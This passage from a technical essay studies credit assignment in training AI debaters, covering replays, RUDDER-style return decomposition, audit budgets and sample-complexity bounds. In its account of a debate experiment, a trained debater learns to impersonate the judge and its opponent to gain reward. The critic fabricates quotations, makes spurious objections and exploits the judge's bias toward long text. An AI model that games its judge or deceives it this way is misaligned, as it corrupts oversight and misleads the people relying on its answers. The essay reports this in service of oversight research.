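GRPO's usual comparison does not meet these conditions for later turns. By turn 3, one debate may be about stress and another about the bridge's history. For this reason, *RTPO* (2026) objects to comparing complete runs, which mixes the effect of a turn with the effects of everything before it.

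*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used replays to train models on mathematics. The method divides a solution into reasoning steps. At the start of each step, the model generates nine continuations of the solution so far, and the share that reach the correct answer is the value of that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. If four of nine continuations succeed before a step and one of nine after it, every token in the step gets an advantage of −0.33.

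The experiments used models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on school and competition problems. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in each case, ahead of PPO, GRPO and several other methods. The replays made each training step up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one.

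The same study tested how well PPO's value model could identify the best next step. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and ran 256 continuations from each to find the best one. For most of the training, the value model picked that step hardly more often than chance, even though it did well on a standard measure of how closely predictions follow rewards. Presumably it had learned which problems were easy, which is little help in choosing between steps on the same problem.

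Researchers also use replays to label data for process reward models. Math-Shepherd, as Zhang describes it, marks a step as correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. OmegaPRM uses a divide-and-conquer search to find such labels with fewer continuations. These Monte Carlo scores measure whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is true. A false step gets a good score if the model usually repairs it, while a difficult calculation later on can lower the score of a true step.

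*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extended replays to teams of models. This is closer to debate, because the other participants react to what changes. The paper's method, C3, replaces one message, lets everyone after it respond afresh, and compares the average reward with that of other messages tried at the same point. In the main test, one model planned the solution to a mathematics problem and another carried it out. With four continuations per message, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking from 16 fresh continuations. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to improve on this measure. A value model trained on the same data reached 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data did not bring it up to C3's level.

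C3 also trained better teams. With eight runs per problem for every method, it reached 82.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, against 74.5% for a method that gives each run a single score and 69.3% for one with a value model. Each figure averages five training runs, which makes the results more reliable than most in this field. But the models were cooperating, and their answers were graded against an answer key.

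Removing a message takes less compute than rewriting it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent's whole contribution. In the bridge debate, removing turn 3 would measure the value of answering Bob at all, because his question about the steel would go unanswered and he would certainly attack that. In their analysis of C3, Chen and colleagues prove that removal shifts the scores of all the alternatives at one point by the same amount, and that further replays don't reduce the shift. The ranking of "355" and "235" would therefore stay the same, but the trainer could not safely compare turn 3 with turn 5.

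### How Google DeepMind trained its debaters

The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues already uses replays of this kind, with a judge instead of auditors. The debaters shared a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems alone. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared debate with training in which the judge read only Alice's solution, and with training on the answer key.

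Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without him and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The researchers consider the stability more important than the extra 2 points, which seems right because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. The comparison uses four debate runs, three runs without Bob and one with the answer key.

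Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But every confirmation lost him votes, and by the end he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They also discuss a similar experiment on easier problems, in which Alice became more accurate but Bob misled the judge with spurious objections.

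When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fifty words, Bob began to invent quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the question. Adding a rebuttal by Alice raised accuracy under the weakened judge nearly to that of the shorter debate under the normal judge, although her rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations. An audit penalty for false quotations would be a natural remedy, and it would apply to Bob as much as to Alice.

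The researchers also trained Alice without Bob and required her to write her solution as short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. This is unfortunate because auditors would find such solutions easier to label.

Alice's opening solution and her rebuttal share a reward, but the sampling makes it more precise than a reward for the whole transcript. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random. It generates the earlier turns once and keeps them fixed, then generates several versions of the chosen turn and continues each to the end of the debate. Training updates the model's weights using only the chosen turn. Kenton and colleagues call this "prefix-then-diverge".

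If the program picks the rebuttal, every version answers the same critique of the same solution. Any difference in reward comes from the rebuttal or from the judge's inconsistency, and penalizing a poor rebuttal does not make the sound opening less likely. If the program picks the opening, each version gets only one critique and one rebuttal, so its reward still depends partly on luck in the later turns. The training algorithm is proprietary, but any method that compares the versions with one another would give a valid comparison for a single turn. The study did not test this sampling against ordinary training on whole transcripts, so it is unknown how much the sampling contributed to the results.

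### Forty-eight audits for one debate

The judge in that experiment could read any number of replays, but auditors can't. The bridge debate has six turns, and trying eight versions of each would take 48 audits. At about five audits per training step, one debate would use up more than nine steps' worth of audits. If one debate in ten is flawed, auditors already need ten audits on average to find one. Using another 48 to find the flawed turn would make the total nearly six times as large, which defeats the purpose of auditing rarely.

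Replaying only Alice's turns cuts the number of audits to 24. If all six turns are replayed, an auditor who has checked the original debate can skip whatever each replay leaves unchanged and read 168 turns instead of 288, the equivalent of 28 full audits. In mathematics, one answer key can grade every replay because the verdict depends only on the final answer. A single outcome check doesn't work when Alice has to defend a fixed position. She always argues that the bridge is safe, so a load test that bends a girder would count against all eight versions of turn 3, including the ones with the true figure.

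Even 48 audits would give a poor answer. According to Chen and colleagues, the variance of an advantage that C3 estimates is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B\,(n-1)}$$

where n is the number of versions of the turn, B is the total number of replays for that turn, and σ² is the variance of the reward after any one version. In their experiments the noise stayed within 10% of this formula. After any version of turn 1, Alice has a 60% chance of writing the false figure later, so σ is 49 points. With eight versions and one audit each, the typical error is 52 points. The true advantage of turn 1 is zero, but the estimate could easily be worse than the −40 that turn 3 deserves. Reducing the error to 10 points would take about 220 audits for turn 1 alone.

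Replays can also miss a flaw if Alice repeats it almost every time. If she wrote "355" 99% of the time, a set of eight versions of turn 3 would include a different figure only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, every version would draw the same penalty, and turn 3 would get no blame. *TreeHCA* (2026) addresses the general problem by steering the search towards continuations that succeed, then adjusting the estimates to account for the steering. An auditor who knows the true figure could help by putting it into turn 3.

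One way to use fewer audits is to train a model to predict their results and let it grade the replays. Nobody appears to have tested such a predictor for debates. It would have few examples of flaws to learn from, since only about ten audits in 10,000 debates would find one. The value models in the experiments on VinePPO and C3 had far more data and still ranked alternatives badly. But they had to predict the outcome of unfinished work, and an audit predictor could read the whole debate, which may make its task easier.

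Random errors in the predictor would do limited harm. If it flags 80% of flawed debates and 10% of sound ones, the average advantage of "355" shrinks from −40 to −28, which the trainer can offset with a larger penalty. Systematic errors are worse. If the predictor is no better than the judge at spotting errors about steel, it gives "355" and "235" the same score and turn 3 gets no blame. If its false alarms occur mainly in debates with a lot of arithmetic, the stress calculation in turn 1 will get blamed every time, and further replays will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

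Training would then reinforce behavior that exploits the predictor's mistakes. Alice learned to impersonate the judge because it worked, and she could likewise learn to exploit a predictor that grades 48 replays for every real audit. The trainer can use the real audits to correct the predictions, dividing each correction by the audit rate as in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. But at an audit rate of 1%, this multiplies each correction by 100, which brings back the rare, enormous penalties.

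### Within the turn and after it

Even a perfect advantage for turn 3 would penalize true claims along with the false one. If Alice supports her false figure there with five correct statements about the girders, all six claims get −40. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defends using a single advantage for each complete action on the grounds that an agent's surroundings change only once the action is finished. That makes sense for a search query, which either finds the document or doesn't, but a debate turn can contain both true and false claims. VETTA's token part could separate them, but only if the value model can distinguish true claims from false ones. Replaying each step as VinePPO does would require 240 audits if each of Alice's three turns had ten steps.

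The other difficulty is that Bob responds to whatever Alice changes. A replay includes his response because it is part of the turn's effect, so a true statement can be to blame in the causal sense. Suppose Alice opens half of her debates with the stress calculation, which leads Bob to ask about the steel, and she then gives the false figure 60% of the time. In the other half she opens with general remarks, Bob brings up rust, and she makes a false claim only 5% of the time. The average penalty is 32.5 points, and the calculation has a true advantage of −27.5. Training on perfect replays would lead Alice to avoid a correct calculation because it leads to a question she answers badly.

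The estimates also go out of date as Bob learns. Kenton and colleagues played Alice and Bob against earlier and later versions of each other, and found that Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%. Keeping Bob fixed would make the estimates last longer, but in the team's preliminary experiments, training Alice against a fixed critic worked no better than training her without one.

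## Can a learned model divide the penalty among the steps?

Replaying a debate requires a new audit for every alternative tried. Fewer new audits would be needed if a model were trained on debates that auditors have already checked, then used to predict the penalty as it reads a transcript. If the predicted penalty is small before turn 3 and rises sharply afterwards, the argument probably went wrong at turn 3. This method is called return decomposition, where the return is the total reward for an episode (here, one debate).

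The method goes back to Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, who wanted to train agents on tasks where the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. A neural network reads the episode and predicts the final return after every step. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its own reward:

$$\tilde r_k = \hat G_k - \hat G_{k-1}$$

Ĝ with the subscript k is the prediction after step k, and Ĝ₀ is the prediction before the first step. In the sum of these changes, every prediction except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

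$$\hat G_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde r_k + (R-\hat G_K) = R$$

R is the actual return and K is the number of steps. The term in brackets is the error in the last prediction, and RUDDER adds it as an extra reward at the end. This correction makes the shares add up to R even if the predictor is very inaccurate.

We can try this on the bridge debate with one event changed. In turn 4, Bob quotes the steel mill's certificate, which gives 235 megapascals, instead of moving on to rust. Alice answers in turn 5 that last year's inspection found no serious rust, and Bob repeats the certificate in turn 6. Auditors check the debate and deduct 100 points (the judge's votes don't matter here). The predictor has learned from earlier audits that about 12% of debates are flawed, so it starts by predicting −12 points.

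| | Turn 1 (Alice) | Turn 2 (Bob) | Turn 3 (Alice) | Turn 4 (Bob) | Turn 5 (Alice) | Turn 6 (Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction after the turn | −12 | −15 | −70 | −97 | −95 | −100 |
| Share of the turn | 0 | −3 | −55 | −27 | +2 | −5 |

The six shares add up to −88, and the −12 from the start brings the total to −100. The −12 belongs to no turn because it is the same whatever Alice writes. Her correct stress calculation in turn 1 gets a share of zero, and the false figure in turn 3 gets the largest share. But the prediction moved only partway toward the full penalty when Alice gave the figure. It came close to −100 when Bob produced the certificate, so 27 points of the penalty fall on the turn that exposed the error.

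### Who pays for Bob's turn?

Deducting those 27 points from Bob would teach him not to point out errors. If one model plays both debaters, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, it would learn this from the very debates in which the criticism worked.

The trainer could ignore Bob's turns and penalize Alice only for her own. Her penalty would then be 53 points, and it would be smaller the better she hid the flaw. If the predictor had detected nothing until Bob spoke, she would have received no penalty for the false figure.

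It makes more sense to treat Bob as part of the situation Alice faces, and to assign each of her turns the points for everything that happens until she speaks again. Turn 3 then gets 82 points, 55 for the claim and 27 for Bob's answer to it, while turns 1 and 5 get 3 each. This preserves the total but assumes that Bob responds to what Alice has just said. If he had saved the certificate for turn 6, the 27 points for his answer would have gone to turn 5, her correct statement about rust.

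Bob needs his own reward, which could be the 35 points by which the prediction fell during his turns. This would encourage him to expose errors, but it would also reward him for any spurious objection that lowered the prediction. The trainer could take back the reward when an audit clears Alice, but this would seldom happen at a 1% audit rate.

If Alice had conceded in turn 5 that the steel withstands only 235, a whole-transcript penalty would have discouraged the concession as much as the false claim. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that call software tools. In a failed run, a failed call and every later attempt to recover from it get the same negative advantage, including retries that execute successfully. Return decomposition would give Alice's concession a share near zero, because the predictor's forecast already included the penalty by then.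 The concession would get a positive share only if the auditors deducted less for withdrawn claims.

### What redistribution preserves

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two tasks strictly return-equivalent if they differ only in how rewards are distributed and every episode has the same expected total reward in both. They prove that such tasks have the same optimal policies, or ways of choosing actions. This is because an optimal policy is one with the highest average total reward, and moving rewards around within an episode doesn't change its total.

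An older technique, potential-based reward shaping, has a similar guarantee. It adds the change in some quantity Φ, the potential, to each step's reward:

$$r'_k = r_k + \Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}$$

If Φ is zero at the start and at the end, the added rewards sum to zero over the episode. If the table's predictions are used as the potential, the turns get the same shares as before, except that the initial −12 goes to turn 1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping keeps the original late reward, so learning can still be very slow. In one of their tests, shaping lagged far behind RUDDER even with potentials based on RUDDER's redistribution.

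The theorem's protection depends on how the trainer uses the shares. The safe way is to credit each turn with its own share plus all the later ones. If we count Bob's replies towards Alice's turns, turn 1 gets −88, turn 3 gets −85 and turn 5 gets −3. Averaged over many debates, this pushes the model in the same direction as the original penalty, with less noise if the predictions are reasonably accurate. Turn 5 now gets little of the blame, but the blame on turn 1 cancels only over many debates, as it does for a value model with a high λ.

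The guarantee does not cover giving each turn only its own share of the penalty, which here would be −3, −82 and −3. Arjona-Medina and colleagues have a further theorem that does cover this, but only for an optimal redistribution, where no action leaves any expected reward or penalty for later. Each share must then equal, on average, the true change in the expected return. This version puts most of the blame on turn 3, but it is the one that depends on the predictor being right.

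Neither version can repair a bad penalty rule. If auditors deduct 100 points whether or not Alice withdraws a false claim, withdrawing it gains her nothing under any redistribution, which may only help her learn this faster. Likewise, a detailed style of argument that draws more total penalties than a sweeping one will still do so after redistribution. The preservation theorem is usually seen as an advantage because it means the method can't corrupt a sound objective, but it also means that anyone who dislikes what the total penalty encourages has to change the total.

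The theorem also covers only a single learner. If Bob is learning too, the trainer has to preserve each debater's own total, and the rule that drops Bob's shares does not preserve Alice's.

### How well RUDDER learned

The original RUDDER experiments began with three artificial tasks. In one, an agent on a 31-by-31 grid could run away from a time bomb for a small immediate reward, or visit the bomb first for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end of the episode. In another, the best two opening moves lost 50 points immediately and gained 150 eighteen moves later, and the moves in between did not matter. RUDDER learned significantly faster than every other method tested, and its advantage grew as the delay got longer.

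The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. PPO with RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and slower on 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23, and a split at least that favorable would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The improvement was considerable on four games chosen for their delayed rewards. In one of them, Bowling, the reward comes at the end of the episode, and RUDDER moved it to the actions that steered the ball.

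*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) gives an idea of how much data the predictor needs. In its test task, an agent decides whether to repair a watch and learns the profit 50 steps later. Repair is profitable for two of the four brands. Over 20 runs, RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to make 95% of its decisions correctly. A rival method, which first tests statistically which parts of the situation the agent's action affects, needed 1,532. It could run those tests because five numbers describe the whole situation, and no such list exists for a debate.

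RUDDER's own figure of 3,327 episodes is discouraging, even though its task has only one yes-or-no decision that matters and every episode reveals its return. At an audit rate of 1%, collecting that many audited debates would take more than 330,000 debates, or about 650 training steps of 512 debates each.

### Other ways to split the total

The crudest alternative divides the penalty equally among the steps. Each of the six turns would get −16.7, which within one debate is equivalent to penalizing the whole transcript. The method relies on harmless turns also appearing in many sound debates, which makes their average share smaller than that of flawed turns.

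Least-squares decomposition learns a score for each step such that the scores add up to the return as nearly as possible:

$$\min_{\hat r}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R-\sum_{k}\hat r(s_k,a_k)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here s is the situation before the step and a is the step itself. The method assumes that the return is a sum of step rewards. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, state this assumption explicitly and think that most tasks satisfy it. A penalty of 100 points for any flawed debate violates it. Suppose that equal numbers of debates contain only false claim A, only false claim B, and both, and that Alice loses 100 points in each debate. The best fit assigns 67 points to each claim, so it predicts too small a penalty for debates with one false claim (67) and too large a penalty for debates with both (133).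 A model that scores a debate by its weakest step would suit this penalty better. Least squares also cannot separate the effects of two claims that always occur together.

Scoring every step of a long episode takes a lot of computation, so *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) scores a random sample of steps and scales up the result. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\frac{T}{|I|}\sum_{k\in I}\hat r(s_k,a_k)\Big)^2\Big]$$

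where T is the number of steps and I is the sample. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) applies this loss to conversations that have a single overall rating.

The scaled-up sum is right on average, but the squared error also penalises its variation between samples. If turn 3 carries the entire −100 and each sample contains two of the six turns, the estimate is −300 in a third of the samples and 0 in the rest. If all six turns carry equal shares, the estimate is always −100. The loss therefore favours spreading the penalty evenly, which is the wrong bias when one step is at fault. When each sample contains only one step, the method reduces to equal shares, averaged over the episodes in which a step occurs. When each sample contains all the steps, it becomes least squares.

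Lin and colleagues' method, Diaster, cuts an episode in two at an arbitrary point and learns scores for the two parts that add up to the return. A part's score can be any function of its contents, so the method can detect a bad combination of steps within a part. A step's reward is the score of the episode through that step minus the score through the previous step, averaged over the histories that could have led there. The step rewards add up to the return on average, but not in every episode. On simulated robots and mazes, Diaster learned faster and performed better than earlier decomposition methods.

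It would still have difficulty with a contradiction. Suppose Alice gives the heaviest lorry's weight as 40 tonnes in turn 1 and 30 tonnes in turn 5, and auditors penalise the inconsistency. A cut between the two turns leaves two unobjectionable parts whose scores must add up to −100. RUDDER handles this more naturally, because its prediction can drop when the second figure appears.

### Results with language models

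*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to mathematical reasoning without training a separate predictor. After each segment of a solution, it measures the probability that the language model itself assigns to a reference answer and a reference solution. The segment's share is the change in these probabilities. On problems from the AIME competition, the method scored 90.8% to GRPO's 85.0% for 2024, 58.3% to 60.0% for 2025, and 47.5% to 44.2% for 2026. With 30 problems a year, the largest difference is fewer than two problems. The two training runs also seem to have scored final answers differently, so redistribution may not fully explain the gaps in score. Redistribution increased the computation needed for training by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

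The bridge debate has no reference solution, but an auditor's written explanation could serve as one. After every turn, the trainer would measure the probability the model assigns to the statement that the steel withstands only 235 megapascals. Alice's turn 3 should lower this probability and Bob's turn 4 should raise it, so Bob would get credit for exposing the error. This is untested and would work only for debates with a written explanation.

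For agents that act over many steps, *SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trains an estimator of how much each step contributes to completing the task. On simulated shopping and household tasks, success rates were on average 2.5% higher than with the best earlier method.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the experiment most like a debate, because the agent has to talk to another model. Every scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is right in both. In one scenario, Leo offers to help Maya with a presentation without knowing whether she can attend, and the private fact is her availability. After each turn, the training program prompts the agent for the plan it would choose now and checks that plan against both versions. A turn earns credit when the agent's plans begin to fit the versions they were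 made in. The last turn gets whatever remains of the final reward, so the credits add up to that reward.

The trained agent succeeded in 28.3% of 240 tests, compared with 26.3% for GRPO, 25.0% for PPO and 20.4% before training. When Kang and colleagues shuffled the credit among the turns, success fell to 26.3%. Where the credit goes therefore seems to matter, though the difference is only five tests. Crediting turns before the other speaker had disclosed the private fact gave a success rate of 25.8%.

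A trainer could write debate problems in pairs too, one with steel that withstands 355 megapascals and one with steel that withstands 235. If Alice claimed 355 in both, she would be wrong in the second, and a program could detect the error without an audit. But this only works for invented problems whose facts the trainer already knows, and audits are meant for problems where nobody has that knowledge in advance.

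In *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent lists its own errors after each run and quotes from the step where each occurred. A program discards errors whose quotation doesn't match the step. A regression of success on the frequency of each type of error then gives each type a weight, and the method uses these weights to divide a limited penalty among the listed steps. On simulated household tasks, an agent trained with FAULT scored 91.0%, while one trained from the same starting model with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares steps taken in the same situation, scored 80.6%. On questions that took only a few searches, FAULT did slightly worse than GiGPO (43.8% against 46.5%), perhaps because an outcome reward is already close to the mistake in such short runs.

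FAULT adds its penalties to the outcome reward, and about 62% of successful runs received one. The preservation theorem therefore doesn't apply, and FAULT can change the agent's objective as well as how fast it learns. That could help if the outcome reward is a poor guide, but it also means that a wrong diagnosis does lasting harm.

### Ten penalties to learn from

All these methods had a result for every training run. Auditing 1% of 10,000 debates would give a debate trainer about a hundred results, of which only ten are penalties. The predictor should train on the audited debates alone, or it will predict hardly any penalty. Auditors choose debates at random, so the audited debates are a fair sample, though a small one.

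*T2SPO* (2026) copes with little data by giving records of past successful runs to a ready-made regression model with fixed weights. It then uses the model's estimates of progress to credit each step. On household and shopping tasks, this gave higher success rates than GRPO. The approach has some appeal for an audit scheme, where sound debates are plentiful and could serve as the successful runs. But progress is a poor measure of truth, because an argument with the false figure in turn 3 is just as far along as one with the true figure.

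With so few penalties, a predictor can easily learn to rely on irrelevant wording. Suppose 5,000 phrases each occur independently in half of all debates. About five of them will appear in all ten penalised debates by chance. If "let's calculate" is one of these, the prediction may drop by 20 points whenever Alice writes it. In an audited debate that turns out to be sound, the correction adds the 20 points back at the last turn, not at the turn containing the phrase. The 99% of debates without an audit get no correction. A trainer who gives each turn only its own share would therefore teach Alice to stop announcing her calculations.

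Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards. They chose a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, partly because errors in consecutive predictions then tend to cancel. This helps with random errors, but not if the network has learned something false about the phrase "let's calculate". Zhang argues more generally that a learned predictor's output is only a proxy for causal credit until someone checks it against replays. Auditing a few replays with and without the phrase could expose this mistake.

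The remaining difficulty is that predictions drop where a flaw becomes visible. Once Bob has quoted the certificate, turn 4 by itself is enough to predict the penalty, and a network that only has to be right at the end can ignore turn 3 altogether. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. Their remedy is to show the network only what has changed since the previous step. That works for video frames, but Bob has to repeat Alice's figure in order to contradict it. Selvakumar's version of RUDDER adds a second safeguard by training the network on its early predictions as well as its last:

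$$L = (\hat G_K-R)^2 + \frac{c}{K}\sum_{k}(\hat G_k-R)^2$$

with c set to 0.5. This rewards the network for recognising trouble early, provided it is able to.

Methods without a predictor can also assign blame too late. Zhu and colleagues had a separate language model mark the decisive error in 300 failed runs. GiGPO put its largest penalty on the marked step in 21 runs, but usually put it several steps later. FAULT, which reads the whole run before assigning blame, matched the marked step in 82 runs.

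A predictor could likewise use the whole debate to score turn 3. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly gives its reward model the final state and action along with the earlier ones. However, shares that depend on later events tend to vary more, which is why Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred differences between successive predictions.

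In the original bridge debate, Bob never questions the steel, so reading to the end wouldn't help. A predictor with no more information about steel than the judge would stay near −12 throughout, and the audit's correction of −88 would fall on Alice's last statement, a true one about rust. Labeling the debate as flawed would not help the predictor choose between "240" and "355" unless it had been trained on enough verdicts from other debates that contained one figure without the other.

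## Can the flawed step be inferred from verdicts alone?

A single verdict shows only that Alice's argument contains a flaw somewhere. Many verdicts can narrow down where, because a sound debate clears every claim in it. Suppose auditors check 100 debates about bridges made of the same steel and find 90 sound. If Alice makes a true claim at random in one debate out of ten, the chance that it appears in none of the 90 sound debates is less than one in ten thousand. So if "355" appears in several flawed debates and in no sound one, it is very probably false. But a true claim that she makes in one debate out of a hundred has a 40% chance of appearing in none of the 90, and if it appears in a flawed debate, the verdicts may never clear it.

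The number of verdicts the trainer needs therefore depends on how often claims recur. It also depends on the length of the argument, though two theoretical results seem to conflict on this point.

### When the total is a sum

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from totals is no harder than learning from a reward for every step, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the transcript. In their setting, every step earns a reward, and the learner sees only the sum. The learner fits step rewards to the sums by least squares and uses them to predict the average total that some new model π would earn. With probability 1 − δ, the error of this prediction is at most a constant times

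$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

H is the number of steps, n is the number of transcripts, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which π takes any step in any situation more often than the model that wrote the transcripts. Doubling the length of an argument requires about eight times as many transcripts for the same accuracy, if C and |𝓡| stay the same.

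This result is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel within a transcript. The proof shows that such errors do little harm. When many debates reach the same situation by different routes and continue in different ways, an error that varied between routes would make some of the predicted totals wrong. The errors that stay hidden are therefore nearly the same for every debate passing through that situation, so they cancel in new debates too. This reasoning does not hold for situations that the transcripts rarely reached, but the coverage coefficient limits how often π can reach them.

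The theorem guarantees accurate totals, but not that the penalty falls on the flawed step. Suppose the fitted rewards deduct 50 points from every opening and add 50 points to whatever Alice says in turn 3. The totals are still correct, and "355" still scores 100 points less than "235". But in a flawed debate, the 100-point penalty is now split equally between the stress calculation and the false figure. This would mislead a trainer who reads each score as a verdict on that turn, but not one who compares alternatives at the same point in a debate.

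Coverage is the harder condition to meet. For a language model, the situation before each step is normally the whole text so far, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that covering situations then means covering entire transcripts. If a new model doubles the probability of each of 20 choices, C is 2 when the situations are short summaries that recur, but about a million when they include the full text. So the theorem is useful for debates only if something like a list of the claims made so far can replace the full text.

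*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) calculates how many more transcripts a learner needs when it has a fixed set of them and no step rewards. To get within ε of the best average total over H steps, the learner needs a number of transcripts proportional to H⁴/ε², whereas the known lower limit with step rewards is proportional to H³/ε². The paper's hardest example has only one situation per step and two options, so the extra factor of H comes entirely from compressing H rewards into one number. Constants aside, a 60-step argument would need sixty times as many audited transcripts as it would with step rewards, which is a large increase but far from exponential growth.

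### How the evidence fades

Exponential growth is what Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, finds for verdicts that depend only on where an argument ends up. In this model, an argument passes through a series of states, where a state is what the argument has established so far, regardless of wording. Suppose step t is either sound or flawed. The two cases lead to different probabilities for the state immediately after it, P if the step is sound and Q if it is flawed. The chi-squared divergence measures how different they are:

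$$\Delta^2=\sum_z \frac{\big(P(z)-Q(z)\big)^2}{Q(z)}$$

where z runs over the possible states. For example, Δ² is 0.2 if the argument is on track 72% of the time after a sound step and 50% of the time after a flawed one.

Later steps blur this difference, because arguments in different states can move to the same next state. A flawed argument may recover and a sound one may go wrong. Let η be the largest fraction of the divergence that any step preserves. At the end of an argument with H steps, at most η^(H−t) Δ² is left. Anyone who wants to tell the two cases apart from the verdicts alone, with error probabilities that add up to at most ε, needs

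$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

verdicts. Solving for the distance H − t, and ignoring a small term for ε, gives the furthest that n verdicts can reach back from the end:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\,\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Emadi calls this the critical horizon. With η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2, auditing all 10,000 debates gives a horizon of 7.60/0.163, or about 47 steps. Auditing 1% of them gives 100 verdicts and a horizon of about 18 steps. Doubling the number of verdicts adds only about four steps to the horizon.

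Raising the penalty F doesn't extend the horizon, since F doesn't appear in the formula. A verdict has two possible values, whether the trainer records them as 0 and −1 or as 0 and −100. Auditing a hundredth as often with a penalty a hundred times as large keeps the average deterrent the same, but here it shortens the horizon by 28 steps.

The horizon is a limit on what is possible, so a step inside it may still be hard to judge. In a simulation with η = 0.7, a very large Δ² of 9 and 1,000 verdicts for each case, a simple test was right 89% of the time for a step one from the end, but no better than chance for a step about 23 from the end. The formula gives a horizon of 26 steps for this case. The experiments on fading used only simulated chains, so the value of η for a real debate is unknown, and the horizon is very sensitive to it. At η = 0.9, the horizon for the 10,000 verdicts would be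 72 steps.

This is consistent with the theorem about sums. In that theorem, the total includes the full reward for turn 1 whatever happens later, whereas in Emadi's model turn 1 influences the verdict only through effects that last to the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also need only get the predicted average right, and misjudging an early flaw hardly changes that average if the flaw hardly changes the verdict. Emadi asks instead whether anyone can tell that the step was flawed. Emadi attributes the difference to a failure of coverage. In long arguments where any step can go wrong, the coefficient C grows exponentially with length.

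Which model suits an audit depends on what the auditors check. If they check only the final answer, later steps can repair or spoil it, and the evidence fades as Emadi describes. If they report whether Alice made any false claim at all, nothing she says afterwards can remove the flaw. The evidence then fades only because later steps may contain flaws of their own. Suppose each later step has a 2% chance of introducing one. Emadi's bound for overlapping states then implies that η is at most 0.98, and using that value gives a much more generous limit:

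| Verdicts | Debates needed at a 1% audit rate | Horizon if η = 0.85 | Horizon if η = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 18 steps | 148 steps |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 33 steps | 262 steps |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 47 steps | 376 steps |

For audits of this kind, distance from the end is probably a lesser problem than the small number of flawed debates.

Auditing several attempts at the same question is a poor way to get more verdicts, because the attempts tend to fail together. If their outcomes have correlation ρ, W attempts are worth only W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating an average. In Emadi's test on grade-school mathematics, ρ was about 0.49, so 16 attempts were worth 2.2. At that correlation, auditing all eight of Alice's attempts at the bridge question would be worth fewer than two audits of unrelated debates. However, attempts that have everything else in common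 are helpful for a different task, comparing "355" with "235".

### Checks along the way

Emadi proposes checking the argument at intermediate points. A check at step u gives a verdict on the state at that step, so evidence about an earlier step has to last only until u. If every step blurs the evidence equally, the checks should be evenly spaced, because the hardest step to judge is the one with the longest wait until the next check. With m evenly spaced checks in an argument of H steps, the longest wait is H/(m + 1) steps, rounded up. A 60-step argument with a horizon of 18 needs three checks, at steps 15, 30 and 45. With a horizon of 47, one check at step 30 is enough. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing had a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for the other schedules.

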